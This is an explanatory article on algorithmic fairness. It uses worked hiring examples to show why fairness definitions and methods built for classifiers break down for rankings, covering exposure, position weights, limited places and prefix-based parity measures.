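# Why fairness methods for classifiers do not carry over to rankings

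## How classifiers and rankers decide, and what fairness means for a classifier

Lenders, universities and employers use two kinds of computer system to choose among people. A classifier puts each person into a category, such as "will repay the loan" or "will not repay". A ranker puts a set of people in order, best first. Because these systems often learn from records of past decisions, they can reproduce past discrimination. Computer scientists have responded with many fairness methods. These are definitions that turn "does not discriminate" into something measurable, and procedures for making a system meet a definition. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Fairness in Ranking*, their survey of the work on rankers, that most fairness research concerns classifiers. Whether the methods also suit rankings depends on how each kind of system produces its output and on what the definitions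 measure.

Hiring is a convenient example because employers want both kinds of output. The average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), and employers use algorithms both to find candidates and to narrow them down to a number that people can interview. Imagine a hiring platform with 100 applications for one job. In one mode, it marks each applicant "qualified" or "not qualified". In the other, it returns an ordered shortlist, which a recruiter reads from the top. The things a ranker orders are *items* (here, applicants), and the items that compete for positions in one ranking form a *pool*.

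### From an application to a mark

Both modes start from *features*, the facts the platform has about an applicant: years of experience, degrees, the words in the résumé. The classifier uses them to predict a *label*, here whether the applicant would do the job well, which nobody can observe yet. To learn the connection, the platform needs past applicants for whom somebody recorded an outcome, such as a performance review or how long the person stayed. Fabris and colleagues warn that labels about employability contain measurement errors that are worse for some groups than for others, because the labels reflect biases in human ratings. So "truly qualified" can only mean "qualified according to the label", and errors in the label affect every definition that relies on it.

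Most classifiers first compute a *score* from the features, ideally the probability that the label is positive given those features, and then compare it with a *threshold* to decide the mark. The chapter *Classification* of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* explains that if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule with the fewest expected mistakes gives a positive mark to everyone whose probability exceeds 1/2. If marking an unqualified person "qualified" is worse than missing a qualified one, the best threshold is higher. The platform marks an applicant "qualified" when $R > t$, where $R$ is the score and $t$ is the threshold.

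Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a design they consider representative of current candidate-job matching. A language model turns the résumé and the job description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it is close to 1 when the texts have similar content. This score is not a probability, but a platform can still compare it with a threshold or sort candidates by it.

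### From scores to an ordered list

The simplest ranker, *score-and-sort*, gives every item a number and orders the items by it. The number may come from a formula that a person wrote. In an admissions example from Zehlike and colleagues, each applicant has a school grade and two test results, all on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the three. The applicant ranked first has 4, 5 and 5, for a score of 14. If there are no ties, an item's position is one plus the number of items in the pool with a higher score.

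In *learning to rank*, the platform learns the scoring function from examples instead. The examples may be past applicants with scores, pairs in which one applicant should come above the other, or complete ordered lists. Training adjusts the function until its output is close to the examples, and the platform then applies it to a new pool. The function is meant to estimate *relevance*, which is how well an item meets the need that the ranking serves. For the hiring platform, relevance can be the probability that the applicant would do the job well, so the same estimate can be used in both modes. Usually the function does *single-item scoring*, which computes an item's score from that item's own features and the query (here, the job description). The alternative is *joint scoring*, in which the function computes all the scores together and one applicant's score may depend on the rest of the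 pool.

To judge whether an order is good, one has to decide how much each position matters. Recruiters pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom, so measures of ranking quality assign each position a *position weight*, its assumed share of attention relative to first place. A common choice for position $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 for the first six positions. The weights fall quickly at first and then slowly. They are a modelling choice, not a law: Zehlike and colleagues point out that the base of the logarithm is an empirical matter, and some models of attention have it fall geometrically, which is much steeper. The same weights can also measure how much attention a person or group receives, known as *exposure*.

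*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) combines relevance with these weights. Multiply each item's relevance by the weight of its position, and add up the results. Suppose the pool contains just six applicants, with relevance 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In its first mode, with a threshold of 1/2, the platform marks the first four "qualified". In its second mode it lists all six in that order, and the DCG is

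$$0.9(1) + 0.8(0.63) + 0.7(0.50) + 0.6(0.43) + 0.4(0.39) + 0.2(0.36) \approx 2.24.$$

Swapping the first and last applicants leaves the plain sum of relevance at 3.6, but the DCG drops to about 1.79 because the strongest applicant is now where few people look. Dividing the DCG by the highest value achievable with the same applicants gives the normalised version, NDCG, which is 1 for the ideal order and about 0.80 after the swap. Normalising lets us compare rankings of different pools, since a pool of strong applicants would otherwise get a high DCG however badly the platform ordered it.

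### Fairness between groups

Withholding the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, usually does little to make a classifier fair. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and a classifier with enough of them can in effect reconstruct the attribute. The standard group criteria therefore compare the classifier's results across groups, regardless of how it works inside.

Suppose that the 100 applicants belong to two groups, and that the platform, in its first mode, produces these counts:

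| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Truly qualified | 30 | 10 |
| Truly qualified and marked "qualified" | 24 | 8 |
| Not truly qualified | 30 | 30 |
| Not truly qualified but marked "qualified" | 6 | 6 |
| All marked "qualified" | 30 | 14 |

$\hat{Y} = 1$ means the platform marks someone "qualified", $Y = 1$ means the person truly is qualified, and $G$ is the person's group. The criteria are defined by probabilities in a population, which the counts estimate.

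*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The platform marks 30 of 60 people in group A (50%) and 14 of 40 in group B (35%), so it violates demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a related standard in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of another group's is presumptively suspect. Group B's rate is 70% of group A's, below that threshold.

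The criterion has well-known weaknesses. An employer that selects the same share of each group satisfies it, even if it chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The criterion also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in the share of members who are truly qualified. In the table, a platform that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

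These objections led Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, to compare only people with the same label. *Equal opportunity* requires that truly qualified people have the same chance of a positive mark whichever group they belong to:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

The platform passes, since 24 of 30 and 8 of 10 are both 80%. *Equalised odds* adds the same requirement for people who are not truly qualified, so both groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The platform passes this too, with a false positive rate of 6 in 30, or 20%, in each group. A perfect classifier always satisfies both criteria. But both depend entirely on the label, so if past managers underrated group B, treating the "truly qualified" equally preserves that bias.

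The remaining criterion concerns the score and not the mark. *Calibration within groups*, as defined by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, requires that among the people in each group who receive score $r$, a fraction $r$ should truly be positive:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g.$$

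Suppose the platform gives a score of 0.8 to everyone it marks "qualified" and 0.2 to everyone else. In group A, these scores match the share of people who are truly qualified, which is 24 of the 30 people with 0.8 (80%) and 6 of the 30 with 0.2 (20%). In group B, the scores are too high. Only 8 of the 14 people with 0.8 are truly qualified (57%), and 2 of the 26 with 0.2 (8%). A recruiter who knew this would have a reason to discount a high score from group B, which calibration is meant to prevent.

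The platform could fix the problem by giving group B scores of 0.57 and 0.08 instead, but the average score among truly qualified people, which was 0.68 in both groups, would then fall to 0.47 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same proportion of positives, a score cannot be calibrated within groups and also give the groups the same average score among the truly positive and the same average score among the truly negative. They do not recommend which condition to give up. In practice, ordinary training often produces approximately calibrated scores, at least when the features reveal group membership, so *Classification* suggests that requiring calibration may change little. Equal selection rates or equal error rates usually take deliberate intervention.

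### Fairness between individuals

Group criteria are averages, so a classifier can satisfy them while a particular person still has a legitimate complaint. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances.

To make the idea exact they need two distances. The first, $d(x,y)$, measures how different applicants $x$ and $y$ are with respect to the job, from 0 (no relevant difference) upwards. The second, $D$, measures how different two sets of chances are. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives applicant $x$ for each possible outcome. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

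$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

This inequality, called a Lipschitz condition, requires that the difference between two people's chances be no greater than the distance between the people. If there are only two outcomes and $D$ is the standard statistical distance, the left side is the gap between their probabilities of being marked "qualified". For example, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

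The definition uses chances because a sharp threshold generally cannot satisfy it. If two applicants have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the distance between them is the difference in their scores, 0.02, then a threshold of 0.50 gives the first a chance of 1 and the second a chance of 0. That gap is fifty times what the inequality permits. A classifier that marks each person "qualified" with probability equal to their score would satisfy the inequality. So would one that gives everyone the same chance, but it would be useless to the employer. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality, which standard linear programming can find.

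Somebody has to choose $d$, which states how similar any two applicants are for this job, and Dwork and colleagues regard justifying such a measure as one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Hardt and colleagues preferred to rely on the label partly because a suitable measure can be hard to find. Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups are similar under $d$, meaning that the members of one group can be matched with the members of the other at a small average distance.

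### Where a method can act

Having chosen a criterion, the platform's engineers can intervene on the data, on the training or on the output.

*Pre-processing* means transforming the features before any training. For demographic parity, the aim is to remove all information about group membership from the features. Any deterministic classifier trained on the transformed features then satisfies demographic parity.

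Changing the training (*in-processing*) means adding the fairness criterion to the training objective. This can lose the least accuracy, because training optimises accuracy and fairness together. However, it requires access to the training data and code, and a technique for one type of model may not work for another.

*Post-processing* adjusts a trained system's output without changing the system itself. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the table, the platform could reach demographic parity by lowering the threshold for group B until it marks 20 of the 40 applicants "qualified" instead of 14. Equal opportunity also needs only one threshold per group. Equalised odds may require choosing between two thresholds at random, with set probabilities, because there may be no pair of fixed thresholds that gives both groups the same two error rates. The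 method needs only scores and group membership at the moment of decision, so it works even when nobody can inspect the system's internals. The usual objection is that it openly holds different groups to different thresholds.

Developers can intervene at the same three points in a ranker, except that adjusting the output means changing the order of the list, or *re-ranking*. *Fairness in Ranking* (Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang, 2023), a tutorial based on the earlier survey, lists nine approaches to fair learning to rank. One works on the data, three change the training, and five adjust the output.

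## What "independent decisions" means and which parts of it a ranking breaks

Zehlike and colleagues see one crucial difference between classification and learning to rank. A classifier labels each item independently, whereas a ranker places items relative to each other, so the outcome for one item depends on the outcomes for the others. *Fair Ranking*, a set of university course notes by Kodati and Meena (2025), illustrates the difference with hotels and search results. Every hotel in a town could have five stars, because hotels earn stars by meeting fixed criteria, but only one web page can come first in a list of search results, however many good ones there are.

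The claim is correct, but "independently" covers at least four assumptions, and different fairness methods rely on different ones:

- The system computes each person's outcome from that person's features alone (*own features*).
- The system may hand out any combination of outcomes, including a positive mark for everyone or for no one (*free combination*).
- The loss and the group rates are sums with one term per person (*additivity*).
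- What an outcome is worth to the person who gets it does not depend on what others get (*fixed worth*).

A decision or measure is *separable* if it splits into one part per person, each unaffected by the others.

Definitions of fairness use "independence" in a different sense. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) defines demographic parity as statistical independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the same independence among people with the same label. These definitions relate a person's outcome to that person's group, while the four assumptions relate it to other people. Either property can hold without the other. The platform in the earlier example violated demographic parity even though it judged every applicant separately. A lottery for one job among 100 applicants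 satisfies demographic parity because everyone has a 1% chance, but one person's win means the other 99 lose.

### A rival joins the pool

Three applicants have scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and then a fourth applies with a score of 0.75. The table shows each applicant's outcome before and after the fourth applies, under three rules: the platform marks everyone above 0.65 "qualified", fills exactly two places, or returns an ordered list.

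| Score | "Qualified" at threshold 0.65 | Gets one of two places | Position in the list |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | yes → yes | yes → yes | 1 → 1 |
| 0.75 (rival) | – → yes | – → yes | – → 2 |
| 0.70 | yes → yes | yes → no | 2 → 3 |
| 0.60 | no → no | no → no | 3 → 4 |

The applicant with 0.70 keeps the "qualified" mark but loses the place, and drops from second to third in the list, where the position weight is 0.50 instead of 0.63. The applicant's résumé and score have not changed, so the own-features assumption fails both for the two places and for the list. It fails because free combination fails. Under the threshold rule, the platform can mark a third applicant "qualified", but it has only two places to fill. A classifier can produce eight combinations of marks for three applicants. Filling exactly two places allows only three combinations, and a complete order without ties allows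 six.

The two-place rule is also a threshold of a kind, since it accepts everyone who scores above the third-highest score in the pool. That threshold was 0.60 before the rival applied and 0.70 afterwards. The platform needs everyone's scores to work out the threshold. It also needs them to work out an applicant's position in the list, which depends on how many applicants have higher scores.

With some rankers, an item's position depends on what the other items are about as well as on how high they score. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph on search and recommendation, describes one such rule, maximal marginal relevance, which diversifies a list as the system fills it from the top. Once a news article is in first place, another article on the same story can lose second place to one on a different story, even if the two are equally useful.

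### Where classifier methods use the assumptions

When Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, each decision uses only the applicant's own score and group. Data about other people went into choosing the thresholds, but the other applicants in today's pool do not affect the decision. As a result, if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does every classifier that applies a threshold to it. This result does not cover an applicant's position in a list, because that also depends on the other applicants.

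Separate thresholds also rely on free combination. In the earlier example, lowering group B's threshold achieved demographic parity by raising the total number of "qualified" marks from 44 to 50, while group A kept its 30. If there are only 44 places, the total cannot rise. Equal rates would then mean selecting 44% of each group, or 26.4 people from group A and 17.6 from group B. The closest whole numbers are 26 and 18, so four people in group A lose their places, and the rates are still slightly unequal.

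Methods that change the data or the training rely mostly on additivity. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives an example with ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded. One of its techniques, *reweighing*, makes some people count more than others in training. Each person's weight is the share of the data that their combination of sex and outcome would have if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Successful women would make up 30% of the data (half of the 60% who succeeded) instead of 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Successful men get 0.75, unsuccessful women 0.67 and the unsuccessful man 2. With these weights, the success rate is 60% for both sexes. Training can use the weights because the loss is a sum with one term per person. The platform multiplies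 each person's term by their weight.

Penalties work in a similar way. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, measure unfairness by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i).$$

$z_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is its average, and $d(x_i)$ is the distance from the person's features to the classifier's decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. If one group tends to lie further towards the favourable side, the sum moves away from zero. Training can either cap the size of this sum or add it to the loss as a penalty. In many classifiers, the loss is also a sum over people.

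The clearest use of additivity is in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which reduces fair classification to minimising a sum of costs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(X_i)\,C_i^1+(1-h(X_i))\,C_i^0\big].$$

The classifier's mark $h(X_i)$ is 1 or 0, and $C_i^1$ and $C_i^0$ are the costs of giving person $i$ a positive or a negative mark. If the classifier selects too few members of group B, the method raises the cost of rejecting them, trains again, and repeats this until the groups' rates are close enough. Changing person $i$'s mark from 0 to 1 changes the total cost by $C_i^1 - C_i^0$, whatever marks the others get. The method covers demographic parity and equalised odds, which compare averages over fixed sets of people. Even for classifiers, it does not cover calibration, because the set of people with a score of 0.8 depends on the classifier.

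For a ranking, discounted cumulative gain is still additive in form, with one term per person, but no term can change alone. In the earlier pool of six, moving the fourth applicant, with relevance 0.6, up to second place puts them ahead of the applicants with 0.8 and 0.7. That applicant's term rises by 0.12, but the terms of the two people who each move down a place fall by 0.10 and 0.05, so the total falls by about 0.03. Moving this applicant up has no fixed effect on the total, because the effect depends on who moves down.

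### When an outcome's worth depends on other people

Fixed worth can fail even for an ordinary classifier with no limit on positive marks. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that evaluations usually assess each decision separately and add up the results. This partly relies on what statisticians call *no interference*, the assumption that a person's outcome is not affected by decisions about other people. In their example, two members of a family apply for loans. The bank can score them separately and approve both, but refusing one may make it harder for the other to repay. Mitchell and colleagues compare the assumption to the utilitarian view that social welfare is the sum of individual utilities.

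*Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) lists four assumptions that confine the usual group criteria to classification. One is that "Decisions for one individual do not impact other individuals." The paper uses the term *conjoined fairness* for cases where measuring a decision's impact on one person requires looking at the decisions about others. When a state draws electoral districts, for instance, how well a district represents a voter depends on who else is in it. In a ranking, the impact of coming second may depend on who came first. The paper also includes the case where hiring one person rules out hiring another later. The problem there is a shortage of places, so the term covers failures of free combination as well as failures of fixed worth. Separating the two helps because adding places would solve the hiring problem but not the voter's.

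How much fixed worth matters in a ranking depends on how people read the list. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) describes exposure as the scarce resource that rankings allocate, largely through position. With the usual position weights, second place is always worth 0.63. These weights restore fixed worth by assumption, because they give a position the same value whoever holds the others. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of valuing positions without regard to context, and mentions that people may read from the top only until they find something satisfactory. Suppose a recruiter reads in order and stops at the first suitable applicant, and each applicant's relevance is the chance that the recruiter finds them suitable. The applicant in second place then has a 10% chance of being read if the first applicant's relevance is 0.9, and an 80% chance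 if it is 0.2.

Blandin and Kash propose to compare people's *welfare*, meaning how good the result is for them, in place of the marks they receive. Their version of demographic parity requires

$$\Pr(W \ge \tau \mid G=A) = \Pr(W \ge \tau \mid G=B),$$

where $W$ is a person's welfare and $\tau$ is the lowest level that counts as a good outcome. Since $W$ can depend on everything the system does, the definition makes sense for rankings too. But somebody has to choose $W$, and the choice can decide the verdict. Let welfare be the chance of being read, and let $\tau$ be 0.6. With the usual position weights as the chances, second place is a good outcome. With the recruiter who stops early, second place behind an applicant of relevance 0.9 is a bad one.

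### Does it follow that the guarantees do not transfer?

The case against using classifier methods on rankings can be written as an argument:

1. A fairness guarantee for a classifier is a mathematical result that holds under certain conditions, which include some of the four assumptions.
2. In a ranking, own features and free combination always fail, and fixed worth often does.
3. A result gives no assurance where its conditions fail.
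4. Therefore, the guarantees do not transfer to rankings.

The conclusion is too strong. When a condition fails, the original proof no longer applies, but the guarantee may still hold for another reason. Each guarantee therefore needs a new proof before anyone relies on it for a ranking. The literature is more careful. Patro and colleagues write that ranking can adopt fairness notions from classification "to a certain extent", with additional attention to the comparative nature of rankings and to how they model utility. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* warns that naive application "often breaks down" and calls for adaptation.

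Some guarantees survive in a ranking if each applicant competes against a random sample from the same population. One example starts with a score that satisfies equalised odds in full, meaning that truly qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do people who are not truly qualified. A truly qualified applicant's position depends on their own score and their rivals' scores. Their own score has the same distribution in both groups, and their rivals are equally strong on average whichever group the applicant belongs to. Truly qualified people in both groups therefore have the same chance of finishing in any given position. The argument uses neither own features nor free combination, and it also works for demographic parity if the two groups have the same overall distribution of scores.

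But this guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, while separate thresholds only equalise the shares above a cut-off. If all truly qualified people score 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, a threshold of 0.65 satisfies equal opportunity, but a ranking still places every qualified person from group A above every qualified person from group B. The guarantee also requires each person's competitors to be random. If members of group B tend to apply for jobs that attract stronger applicants, they will rank lower with the same scores.

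Finally, the guarantee holds on average over many pools and may not hold in any one of them. How much that matters depends on what the system ranks. A web page competes in a new list with every search, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes this repetition as an opportunity to make up for the dependence within each list. It also notes that a person applies for relatively few jobs in a lifetime. An applicant who happens to face strong competition may not apply for enough other jobs for the luck to even out.

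The argument's opening premise also needs qualifying. Own features and free combination concern which outcomes people can get, so when they fail, a guarantee about outcomes may fail too. Additivity mainly makes training practical. Without it, the platform may be unable to train by adding up per-person losses, but it can still measure whether the outcomes meet a criterion.

### If the scores are still independent

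A defender of classifier methods could reply that most rankers use single-item scoring, so they score each applicant as a classifier does and then sort the scores. On this view, sorting changes nothing important.

This is right about the scores. The applicant with 0.70 still had 0.70 after the rival with 0.75 applied. If the scores are calibrated within groups, 70% of the people with that score are qualified, however the platform uses it. So guarantees about what a score means carry over to a ranker that uses the same score.

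However, people experience the resulting ranking. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* answers the objection by pointing out that even if a system estimates each item's usefulness independently, it must turn the estimates into a single ranking, in which only one item can be first. Sorting makes each item's position depend on the other items, but this happens too late for a single-item score to take it into account. Such a score also cannot respond to the make-up of the pool, although fairness between groups may depend on it. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) use this limitation to prove that single-item scores cannot always achieve the best balance between usefulness and fairness.

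### If a classifier also has limited places

A more damaging objection is that none of this is special to rankings. The employer with two vacancies had the same problem, even though "hired" and "not hired" are classification labels. Zehlike and colleagues treat choosing a set of people as a special case of ranking in which the order among those chosen is ignored. Kamiran and Calders were already considering limited loans and university places in 2011. To deal with these limits, they assumed that the classifier's overall share of positive labels should be similar to the share in the training data.

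Selecting a fixed share of applicants on average does not guarantee filling a fixed number of places. If a platform gives each of 100 applicants a separate 2% chance, it selects two on average, but it selects exactly two only about 27% of the time and nobody about 13% of the time. The platform can decide on each applicant separately if it only needs the right average, but to fill exactly two places it must make each decision depend on the others. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) argues that most work on fair classifiers minimises the expected loss over a whole population, which may be unrealistic when the number of positions is fixed. Choosing exactly a fixed number of people has become a separate topic called *cohort selection*, studied for example in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

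Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021) make the same distinction in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*. They argue that the usual criteria suit problems with no limit on acceptances, such as credit card approval, which they regard as classification, but not problems with limited places. They study an employer who considers applicants one at a time and hires those whom a classifier marks "qualified" until the places are full. Their alternative criterion, *equal selection*, requires each place to be as likely to go to a qualified member of one group as to a qualified member of the other. They prove that a classifier with equal opportunity achieves this only if truly qualified members of each group make up the same share of the whole applicant population.

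The earlier counts illustrate this result. The platform marked 44 people "qualified", including 24 truly qualified members of group A and 8 of group B. Suppose applicants arrive in random order and a single job goes to the first one marked "qualified". The chance that it goes to a truly qualified member of group A is 55%, compared with 18% for group B, so equal selection fails. But group A had 30 truly qualified applicants and group B had 10, so each of these 40 people had the same chance of getting the job, about 1.8%. Equal opportunity therefore still holds when there is only one job.

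Khalili and colleagues show that the usual criteria do not achieve equal selection, a different goal that means selecting from each group equally often regardless of its size. In their example, 90 qualified applicants from one group and ten from another compete for three positions. If the employer picks at random, all three positions go to the larger group about 73% of the time, which they regard as a failure of diversity. Equal selection would give each member of the smaller group nine times the chance of a member of the larger one. An employer may want that, but would have to justify it separately.

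Still, the objection shows that the boundary depends on whether places are limited, which the words "classification" and "ranking" indicate only roughly. An employer who marks applicants "qualified" and then hires two of them has a ranking problem, or at least the part of it that comes from scarcity. A list is close to a classification problem, despite its order, if a recruiter is certain to read all of it with equal care and there are enough vacancies for everyone suitable. Most rankings have limited places even when the platform returns every applicant, because each position holds one person and the positions near the top get more attention. They also raise the question of how much better one position is than the next, which a plain choice of two people does not.

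## Equal selection rates do not give equal exposure

Suppose the hiring platform shortlists four of 40 applicants. Groups A and B have 20 applicants each, and the shortlist contains two from each group, so both selection rates are 10% and demographic parity holds. If each group has ten truly qualified applicants, and everyone on the shortlist is one of them, equal opportunity holds too. But the recruiter still reads the four in some order. From first place to last, the groups might appear as AABB or as ABBA. With the usual position weights, the shortlisted members of each group get this much exposure on average:

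| Order | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AABB | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| ABBA | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Group B gets 43% less exposure than group A in the first order and 21% less in the second. Both orders have the same selection rates and true positive rates, because these depend only on who is on the shortlist. No fixed order of these four people gives the groups equal exposure. The platform can equalise exposure on average, for example by tossing a coin between ABBA and BAAB, which gives each group 0.64.

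Researchers still apply the classifier criterion to rankings at a single cut-off. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, as the difference between the shares of two groups that reach the top $k$ positions. The result depends on $k$. At $k=4$, the difference is zero for both AABB and ABBA. At $k=2$, it favours group A in AABB and is zero in ABBA. At $k=3$, ABBA appears to favour group B, which has two of the top three places, although group A gets more exposure over the whole list.

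### Fair classifiers can reorder people within a group

Group criteria at a threshold also do not detect changes in the order within each group. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured the size of these changes in *Reranking Individuals*. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, ranging from 649 students to 60,420 Dutch census records, and applied seven fairness methods to each. They compared the order of people's scores within each group before and after applying the methods.

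Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of all pairs of people that kept their order minus the share that switched. It is 1 for an identical order, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a complete reversal.

| Method | Changes | Kendall's tau within groups |
|---|---|---:|
| Learning Fair Representations | Data | −0.01 to 0.62 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Data | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Training | 0.68 to 0.95 |
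| Meta Fair Classifier | Training | −0.87 to 0.94 |
| Three post-processing methods | Output | 1 |

The most striking case is Learning Fair Representations on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict high incomes from US census records. The method shrank the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 26 percentage points to half a point, but it marked only 0.5% of people positive, when 23.9% had high incomes. The order within each sex also became essentially random, so a ranker that used these scores would be almost useless. On the Dutch data, the method closed the gap by marking everyone positive.

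Goethals and colleagues used default settings, so the extreme results may reflect failed training more than the methods. The milder changes are harder to explain that way. Disparate Impact Remover tries to preserve the order within groups when it changes the data, yet about 14% of the pairs of women in the Adult dataset changed order. Some of these reversals may come from retraining alone, since two runs of the same network rarely produce identical scores.

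The post-processing methods get a perfect 1 because they do not change the scores. But the method that enforces equalised odds randomly chooses which predictions to change, so a person can lose a positive prediction while someone in the same group with a lower score keeps one.

Reordering people within a group makes sense only if the scores are also biased within that group. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the original scores already put the members of each group in the right order, separate thresholds are enough. But if past managers underrated mothers, for example, a score learned from their reviews would place mothers too low among women. A change of order affects a classifier's decisions only when it moves somebody across the threshold, but in a ranking every switch changes two people's positions.

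### Checking parity at several cut-offs

An early response was to check parity repeatedly on the way down the list. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, reasoned that a ranking has no simple positive outcome, only better and worse positions, and that parity matters more near the top. They compare the make-up of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with that of the whole list. Each such top section is a *prefix*. One of their measures is

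$$\text{rND}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=10,20,\dots}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\left|\frac{|S_k|}{k}-\frac{|S|}{N}\right|.$$

$|S_k|$ is the number of people from the protected group in the top $k$, $|S|$ is their number in the whole list of $N$, and $Z$ is the largest value the sum can take. The result ranges from 0 (fairest) to 1. A second measure, rKL, replaces the difference in shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

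The choice between rND and rKL affects how large the difference between two rankings appears. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants, treating black defendants as the protected group. When they ordered the list by a score for the risk of reoffending, rND was 0.44 and rKL was 0.17. When they ordered it by the number of prior arrests, rND fell by about half, to 0.23, but rKL fell by about three quarters, to 0.04. Neither measure shows which group is nearer the top, or whether being there is good, which it isn't when the list starts with the highest risk.

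Checking only every tenth position can also miss differences in exposure. Suppose a list of 20 people has five men, then five women, then five more men, then five more women. The top 10 and the top 20 are both half women, so rND is 0, but the women get 35% less exposure than the men on average. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) avoids this by checking every prefix from the top 1 to the full list. This creates another problem, because the top 1 contains only one person and can never match a mixed pool. Zehlike and colleagues also note that the full list always matches perfectly.

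*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) contrasts prefix measures with those that use explicit position weights. Prefix measures also assume a pattern in how attention falls down the list, but the assumption is built into their cut-offs and discount. With explicit weights, anyone can see and change it.

### Comparing groups by exposure

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* illustrates the problem with six applicants for a software engineering job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. The men's position weights average 0.71 and the women's 0.39, so the women get 45% less exposure although their average relevance is about 4% lower.

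The paper's text gives the shortfall as 30%, but its weights give 45%. The lower figure may come from subtracting the two averages, which gives 0.32. The shortfall also depends heavily on the weights. If attention halves with each position, the women get 87.5% less. The paper adds that bias among just 3% of employers could have produced the original gap in relevance.

As with the shortlist of four, a fixed order often cannot equalise exposure, so the paper considers lotteries over orders. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ gets position $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that position, the person's expected exposure is

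$$E_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,w_j.$$

Let $E_G$ be the average exposure in group $G$ and $U_G$ its average relevance. The paper also assumes that an employer clicks on an applicant after looking at them and finding them relevant. The expected clicks for person $i$ are therefore $E_i$ times that person's relevance, and $C_G$ is the average expected clicks in group $G$. Each of the paper's three criteria requires a ratio between the groups to equal 1. The last column gives each ratio, men's value over women's, when the platform sorts the six applicants by relevance.

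| Criterion | Requirement | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Demographic parity | $E_A=E_B$ | 1.82 |
| Disparate treatment | $E_A/U_A=E_B/U_B$ | 1.75 |
| Disparate impact | $C_A/U_A=C_B/U_B$ | 1.82 |

*Demographic parity* of exposure replaces equal selection rates but also ignores merit. For the six applicants, it lowers the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) by only 0.4%. But according to the paper, the criterion would lead to the same lottery if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The DCG would then fall by more than a fifth.

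The *disparate treatment* criterion requires each group's average exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. Here it would give the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. Like equal opportunity, it takes merit into account, but the two differ. With positive marks in place of exposure, disparate treatment would require the same number of marks per truly qualified person in each group. The platform in the first classification example satisfied equal opportunity but would fail this requirement, because it gave group A 30 marks for 30 qualified people and group B 14 marks for 10.

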